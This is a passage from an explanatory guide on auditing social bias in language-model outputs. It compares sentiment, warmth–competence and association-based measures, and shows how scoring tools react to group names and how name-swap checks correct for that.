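An auditor can also ask for a wider range of tone. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) found that small open models' stories about two characters were mostly cheerful, with the characters helping each other. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B for stories about difficulties and conflict, the number of concepts associated with one gender nearly doubled, from 444 to 853. For race and religion, the number rose by only 3% and 5%, but the concepts changed. For example, "struggles to communicate" came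 up much more often for Asian characters.

Such prompts may reveal associations that don't appear in a cheerful story, but they may also create associations that ordinary users would rarely encounter. Pan and colleagues also tested thousands of concepts and accepted those that passed a 5% significance test, so some of the associations are probably due to chance.

### Praise in reference letters

Reference letters are a natural test of positive text because they are written to recommend someone. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from minimal details such as a name, age and occupation. For each kind of word, they divided the odds of it appearing in letters for men by the odds in letters for women, so a ratio above 1 means the words were more common for men. The ratio was 1.08 for ability, 1.07 for leadership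 and 0.91 for communal words, which express warmth and concern for others. These differences fit the stereotype but are small, and with so few letters they could be partly due to chance.

The larger test used Wikipedia biographies, with names and genders changed so that men and women had the same careers. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a smaller model, wrote 4,228. One classifier counted the positive sentences in each letter. Another counted the sentences that were "agentic" rather than "communal", meaning that they present someone as assertive, influential or taking the initiative.

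Letters for men scored higher on both measures. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, calculated from the published t-statistics assuming that each model wrote equal numbers of letters for men and women.

| Model | Gap in positive sentences | Gap in agentic sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 0.05 | 0.26 |

A sentiment audit would have found that ChatGPT's letters favoured men, but it would have needed about three times as many letters as an audit of agentic language to be equally reliable. Alpaca's agentic gap was nearly the same size, but its sentiment gap was not significant at the 5% level, so an auditor who used only sentiment could have concluded that Alpaca treated men and women about equally.

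A sentiment score does not distinguish praise for warmth from praise for competence, so it can miss stereotypes in positive text. Given the same biography, ChatGPT praised a woman as "great to work with" and a man as "a standout in the industry".

Wan and colleagues also examined claims in the letters that the biographies didn't support. In ChatGPT's letters for women, these claims were less agentic than the letters as a whole, and in its letters for men, they were more positive. This difference is good evidence that the model adds stereotypes that were not in the biographies.

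### Stories about sexual and gender minorities

Training a model to be polite doesn't make everything it writes positive. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people and three models how society views women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. The models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

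People's average ratings of the groups' warmth and competence fell between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, while the models' fell between 3 and 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still placed the groups in much the same relative positions as people did, with women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. The difference between people and models was clearer when participants chose their own keywords. People's most frequent words for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird" and "weak", while GPT-3.5's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive".

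Ostrow and Lopez then had the models write descriptions and stories, 50 for each group. They scored the texts by matching words to Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's lists. If a word wasn't on the lists, they measured its cosine similarity to the average embedding of eleven warmth words and to that of eleven competence words, and counted it if the similarity was above 0.55. Because all 22 words were favourable, the scores mostly reflect how much of a text concerns each dimension.

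The scores for generated text agreed less with people's answers than the models' survey responses did. Texts about most groups contained more warmth words than competence words, and the ranking of groups on competence roughly followed the survey. The strongest evidence came from reading the stories. In one, other characters condemn a bisexual person as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". Stories about nonbinary people and lesbians often focused on discrimination and being misunderstood.

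A sentiment score might well detect this difference, because words such as "threat" are negative. Ostrow and Lopez didn't test one, and the result would be hard to interpret. The villagers' hostility lowers the score even if the story sympathises with its main character, and a happy ending might raise it again. Words such as "courageous" and "resilient" raise competence scores, although in these stories they often imply that the character has suffered. A sentiment score could detect that suffering, whereas a competence score counts these words as praise.

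### When the two kinds of score favour different groups

In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), valence and warmth–competence scores for the same generated texts differed on which group a model favoured. The researchers had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories. They compared each summary with its interview so that differences between the people's lives would not count as model bias.

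Valence, measured with an emotion word list, rose most for white men. Warmth, measured with embeddings, rose most clearly for Black men, while competence rose most for white men. A sentiment audit would therefore have shown that the models favoured white men, but not that they made Black men seem warmer.

The two Llama models also raised dominance scores for Black men. Words of Warmth uses dominance ratings as its competence scores, so an auditor using that list might have found that competence rose for Black men, contrary to the embedding score. The choice of competence measure can therefore change which group appears more competent.

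Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews and rated the summaries from 1 to 4. On average, they rated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of white people's stories higher than its summaries of Black people's stories for both warmth (2.75 against 2.25) and competence (3.67 against 2.79). These ratings don't directly contradict the embedding scores, because the students judged the finished summaries, including their tone, while the program measured changes from the interviews. Eight interviews are too few to show which measure is better.

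The students also noticed that a summary can become too positive through omission, since the models often left out painful events, such as the death of a brother, or mentioned them only briefly. An auditor can't detect a missing event by scoring the summary alone and has to compare it with its source. Subbiah and colleagues don't report how valence correlated with warmth or competence across summaries, and they note that many of the differences were small.

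### Stereotypes outside both scores

In the taxonomy study, warmth and competence covered about 54% of the characteristics. Adding other topics raised coverage to 93.5% for ChatGPT and 88.4% for Mixtral. The table shows how often some of the other topics came up. One characteristic can count toward several topics, including warmth or competence.

| Topic | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
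| Political and religious beliefs | 6.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Social and economic status | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Appearance | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Emotions | 7.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Health | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

A sentiment score may detect some stereotypes, such as an association between a group and illness. It is less useful for beliefs, because calling a group conservative or religious is not clearly positive or negative. Nicolas and Caliskan used the characteristics associated with each group to predict how positively each model rated the group overall. For ChatGPT, the valence of the characteristics explained 24% of the variation in ratings, and adding measures of their topics raised this to 53%. The increase was smaller for Mixtral (from 28% to 43%) and Llama 3 (from 29% to 34%).

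Another approach is to look for associations directly instead of scoring texts for chosen qualities. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. Three other language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including age, religion and occupation.

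For each attribute in a prompt, Le Jeune and colleagues calculated how much more often another attribute appeared than usual:

lift = share of stories with attribute b when the prompt gives attribute a / share of stories with attribute b overall

The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. Some are harmless, such as the one between children and being a student. The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and classed an association as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a five-point scale.

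Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows some of them, with figures from Le Jeune and colleagues' online summary.

| Attribute in the prompt | Associated attribute | Models (of 23) | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonbinary | works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| Low income | basic education | 23 | 2.6 |
| Christian | basic education | 12 | 2.7 |
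| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |

Lift can make rare associations look large. If 0.5% of all characters were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that 4.4% of characters in business, finance or law were Jewish. Few characters in these jobs would be Jewish, but the models would still be reproducing an old antisemitic stereotype much more often than chance would explain.

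A pleasant story about a successful Jewish banker could score highly for sentiment and competence, so neither score would reveal the stereotype. Competence scores might detect the association between low income and basic education if the stories used words such as "uneducated", but would be less likely to if the stories only mentioned that the main character had left school early.

More capable models produced slightly more harmful associations on this test. They do much better when asked to recognise bias. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, but its stories contained harmful associations similar to those in other models' stories.

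Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them.

Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to judge which associations were harmful. The models' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's, but they underestimated harm for attributes such as age, religion and income, and slightly overestimated it for gender. An auditor who replaced the human raters with a model would therefore risk overlooking some kinds of stereotype. The human ratings are also limited, because about 90% of the raters were white, and people in the UK may not recognise a stereotype that is harmful in India or Brazil.

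*StereoTales* can find unexpected combinations only among its 19 attributes, which don't include warmth or competence. If a model's stories presented older accountants as kind and younger ones as brilliant, the method would record the same occupation for both and miss the difference. An auditor could catch it by also recording the personality traits in each story and testing whether they vary with the attribute in the prompt.

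## When the scoring tool reacts to the group's name

Suppose a program scores "The disabled man opened the door" lower than "The man opened the door". Neither sentence praises or criticises anyone, so the difference comes from the program. An auditor who used it to compare a model's texts about disabled and non-disabled men would find a gap between the groups even if the texts differed only in the word "disabled".

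VADER can score a sentence lower because it names a disability. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) describes a test that runs 1,560 template sentences about disability through several scoring programs. In a follow-up, *Automated Ableism* (2023), sentences from four of the six templates averaged −0.31 on VADER with one set of disability terms, −0.18 with another, and about zero when they named no disability. In a more positive template, the first set of terms lowered the average from 0.49 to 0.15.

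Other programs react to different terms. TextBlob scored most sentences with the first set of terms as neutral, but those with the second set averaged about −0.23. Sentences mentioning attention deficit disorder averaged −0.57 with VADER, −0.04 with Google's sentiment service and exactly zero with TextBlob. Switching programs could therefore change which disability a model seems to disparage.

### Which names affect which tools

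Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, tested four tools that auditors often use. They attributed sentences expressing stereotypes to different groups, as in "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic" and "Females usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic". The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest average score when only the group's name changed. DistilBERT here is a trained sentiment classifier, and Detoxify scores how toxic a text is.

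| Names compared | VADER | DistilBERT | Regard classifier | Detoxify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three genders | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Five professions | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Three races | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Four religious groups | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.080 |

The large regard gap for religion comes almost entirely from sentences about atheists, which had an average negative score of 0.67. The averages for Christians, Jews and Muslims were all between 0.51 and 0.53. Detoxify's gap for race comes from sentences about "Blacks", which had an average toxicity score of 0.27, compared with about 0.10 for "Whites" and "Asians".

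VADER's near-perfect result is consistent with the disability tests. Its word list apparently has no ratings for words such as "Muslims" or "Females", so swapping them doesn't change the score, but it does rate some words that name disabilities. VADER can therefore be safe for comparing text about men and women but misleading for comparing text about disabled and non-disabled people.

An important limitation of Demchak and colleagues' design is that the named group holds the opinion rather than being described. The tools might therefore react more or less strongly to the name in an ordinary audit.

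Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, ran similar tools on 8,640 sentences that differ only in a name or another word indicating gender or race. A trained sentiment classifier scored sentences about women about 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European American names about 0.03 higher than those with African American names. The regard classifier's gaps were about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues call the bias moderate for sentiment and weak for regard. "Moderate" overstates the sentiment gaps, which were only 0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations, since the usual convention calls 0.2 small.

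The results of Demchak and colleagues mostly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. Both studies found small regard gaps for gender and race. Demchak and colleagues called the regard classifier the most biased of their four tools, but the large gap they found was for religion, which Zhang and colleagues' sentences don't mention.

Zhang and colleagues also scored 1,508 pairs of sentences in which crowd workers had expressed a stereotype about one group and then substituted another. The average difference in VADER scores was close to zero over all the pairs, but the stereotypical sentence scored 0.43 lower for social class, 0.26 lower for disability and 0.16 lower for age. They attribute the gap for class to the word "poor", which VADER scores as negative even when it only identifies the group. For age, they point to words such as "elderly". The number in "an accountant aged 67" doesn't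 affect the VADER score, but the word "elderly" alone might lower it.

Trained sentiment classifiers can also react strongly to some groups' names. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write varied test sentences, swapped the groups in them, and ran them through 14 popular classifiers. The score changed by more than 0.2 in 20.5% of the tests for disability and 5.8% of those for gender. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a test was counted if the scores for any two versions of a sentence differed by that much, and the four disability terms make six pairs, while "he" and "she" make only one.

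### Language models as sentiment classifiers

Using a language model as the scoring tool may not prevent it from reacting to a group's name. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) found that five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, misclassified between 62.5% and 91.3% of social media texts that people had labelled neutral. Smaller classifiers trained on the same kinds of text misclassified only 21–27%. GPT-3.5, for example, rated "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative because it associated Monday with work.

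Such errors matter for a bias audit if they are more common in texts about one group. Chen and colleagues tested 24 categories of words, including words about family, women and religion, and found that for many categories the error rate changed with the share of such words in a text. If a model mentioned women's families more often than men's, the classifier could score texts about women and men differently even if the remarks were neutral. The reported correlations are probably higher than they would be for single texts, because the researchers sorted texts into sets with similar shares of these words and used each set's average error rate.

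In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues tested more directly how naming a race affects sentiment classification. They trained ten language models to classify sentiment and tested them on sentences that differed only in the race named. On the first set of sentences, most of the models misclassified text about White people as negative more often than average, and all ten misclassified it as positive less often than average. The pattern was similar when they prompted models for a label without training them for the task.

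Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. English writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is White, so "a White president" is an unusual phrase that the model may handle badly. This explanation is plausible, and they found similar irregularities for other groups that writers usually leave unnamed. Testing it properly would require training a language model on text that names every group equally often, which they have not done.

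These models are all old, but newer ones can have a related problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent models on detecting hate speech. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95% on a standard test, but changing only the targeted group reversed the classification for 10.5% of hateful sentence templates with Hy4 and 0.9% with MiniMax. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a classifier treats groups alike, and an auditor has to test each model separately.

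### Warmth and competence scores

Words of Warmth, Mohammad's list of human word ratings, includes many nouns and adjectives that name groups. Mohammad reports that "disabled" has a very low competence rating. "Grandmother," "mother" and "father" are all rated high on warmth, but "grandmother" is rated low on competence while the other two are rated high. Stories about grandmothers could therefore seem to stereotype older people as warm but incompetent, even if every grandmother in them worked as a judge.

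A word that names a group can greatly change the score of a short text. Suppose a description contains four words with an average competence rating of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, and "disabled" is rated −0.8. Adding "disabled" lowers the average to (4 × 0.3 − 0.8) / 5 = 0.08, although the description of the person's abilities is unchanged.

The effect is also uneven. Naming disabled people directly affects the score, but the words "muslim", "jew" and "lgbtq" do not, because they are not in the list. Mohammad asked raters to judge what most English speakers would think and warns that the list may preserve historical prejudices about some groups.

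Embedding scores depend on the whole text, including the group's name. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) notes that word embeddings contain known group stereotypes, so the name may already lie towards the cold or incompetent end of an axis. For this reason, Fraser and colleagues removed words such as "black" and "white" before scoring the words people associated with different groups.

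No published study appears to have tested a warmth or competence score by swapping group names in fixed sentences. There is good reason to expect these scores to react to the name, but the size of the reaction is unknown for the scores that auditors use.

### The name-swap check

An auditor can measure a tool's reaction by putting different group names into the same sentences:

tool gap = average score with group A's name − average score with group B's name

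The simplest version uses short neutral sentences, so the result may not apply to longer texts. Suppose a disability term had a rating of −1.3 in VADER's word list. The table uses VADER's formula to show how much the term would change the scores of three texts.

| Text | Sum of other ratings | Score without the term | Score with the term | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0.000 | −0.318 | −0.318 |
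| Sentence containing "great" | 3.1 | 0.625 | 0.421 | −0.204 |
| Long, favourable letter | 20 | 0.982 | 0.979 | −0.003 |

If generated texts about disabled people scored 0.15 lower than texts about other people, subtracting the tool's gap on neutral sentences would give −0.15 − (−0.318) = 0.168. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model favoured disabled people. The fixed sentences should therefore resemble the generated texts in length and tone, and mention the group about as often.

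A better method is to swap the names in the generated texts themselves. Suppose a model writes 200 descriptions of accountants and 200 of disabled accountants. The auditor scores every description twice, once with each name:

| Texts the model wrote about | Average score with "disabled accountant" | Average score with "accountant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled accountants | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Accountants | 0.45 | 0.55 |

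The ordinary group gap compares each set of texts under its original name, so it is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. Changing only the name lowers the score by 0.12 in the first set and by 0.10 in the second, an average tool gap of −0.11. Keeping the name the same and comparing the two sets gives −0.05 in one column and −0.03 in the other, an average of −0.04. The two parts add up to the original gap:

−0.15 = −0.11 (reaction to the name) − 0.04 (difference in the rest of the text)

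If chance typically moves such a gap by about 0.03, the original gap of −0.15 is far too large to be chance, but the remaining −0.04 could be. An auditor who skipped the check would report strong evidence of bias in the model when most of the gap came from bias in the tool.

Some texts no longer make sense after a swap. Kardkovács and colleagues' language model turned a Christian Sunday school teacher into a Muslim "Friday school teacher", a role that, as far as they know, doesn't exist. Small changes in wording can also change the result. Swapping "he" and "she" in one of their sentences about programming revealed no bias, but swapping them in a paraphrase did. The check therefore needs many sentences, and someone should read a sample of them.

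Another difficulty is that writers seldom name some groups. A model asked about a White accountant may never write "White", so a tool's reaction to that word would not affect the gap. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing a version that names no race, or one with a placeholder such as "[RACE]". The version that names no race is not a perfect baseline, because readers and models may still associate it with people of various races.

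Some auditors instead subtract the score of a comparison text written by people. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) subtracts the negative regard score of a Wikipedia passage from that of a model's text on the same subject. This also removes much of the tool's reaction to the name if the two texts mention the group about equally often.

### What masking loses

Masking, which Dhamala and colleagues used in *BOLD*, replaces group names with a neutral word such as "XYZ" before scoring. It is simpler than swapping and doesn't require a plausible version of each text for every group.

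But many other words reveal the group. Kardkovács and colleagues' test sentences mentioned a kippah for Jewish people and a turban for Sikhs, and a tool might react to these words as well. Pronouns reveal gender, and removing every such clue could mean rewriting the text.

Masking can also remove the evidence an auditor is looking for. "She is surprisingly good at maths for a woman" is insulting because of its last word, and if the ending becomes "for an XYZ", a reader can't tell whether the sentence is an insult. If a model mentions an accountant's disability in every sentence of a reference letter, the repetition is unequal treatment, but a score may no longer reflect it after masking. Words such as "poor" are especially hard to handle, because an auditor should mask them when they identify a group but not when they describe someone's work.

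An auditor can also change the embedding model. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) describes further training that removes warmth and competence associations from group names but keeps them for trait words such as "friendly". In principle, the auditor could then leave the text intact. But the training covers only chosen group names, so the auditor would still need the swap check for other names and for indirect clues such as clothing.

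### False agreement between scores

If a sentiment score and a competence score both react to the same names, they can agree about a bias that isn't in the text. Suppose a model writes equally good descriptions of two equally common groups. Apart from the names, the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If naming group A lowers both scores by 1, both show a gap of −1. The name also adds 0.25 to the covariance of the scores and to the variance of each, so their correlation across all the texts is:

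0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

An auditor could easily mistake the matching gaps for confirmation from two independent measures. More texts would make the mistake more convincing, because averaging removes random variation but not the reaction to the name. With many groups, the correlation between the two tools' average scores would approach the correlation between their reactions to the names.

Different tools may react to a group's name in similar ways because they learn from people who share the same stereotypes. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that people labelled slightly more texts as hate speech when they saw the group mentioned as highly competent. They also disagreed more about texts mentioning groups they saw as less competent. A classifier trained on such labels could score texts partly by how competent people think a group is, although nobody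 designed it to measure competence. A sentiment classifier might do the same if stereotypes influenced the labels it was trained on.

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) takes a majority vote of three sentiment classifiers to reduce the bias of any single one. The result matched the researchers' own labels for 83.5% of 200 sentences. A vote can correct one classifier's mistake, such as a reaction to a group's name, only if the other two don't make the same mistake.

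The correlation between sentiment and competence scores within each group can help reveal false agreement. In the example with two groups, it is zero because every text about a group carries the same name. This test is less reliable if some texts repeat the name more often, since each repetition may lower both scores again. Swapping the names is a more direct test. If the sentiment and competence gaps both disappear when the two sets of texts carry the same name, the gaps came from the name rather than from what the model wrote about each group.
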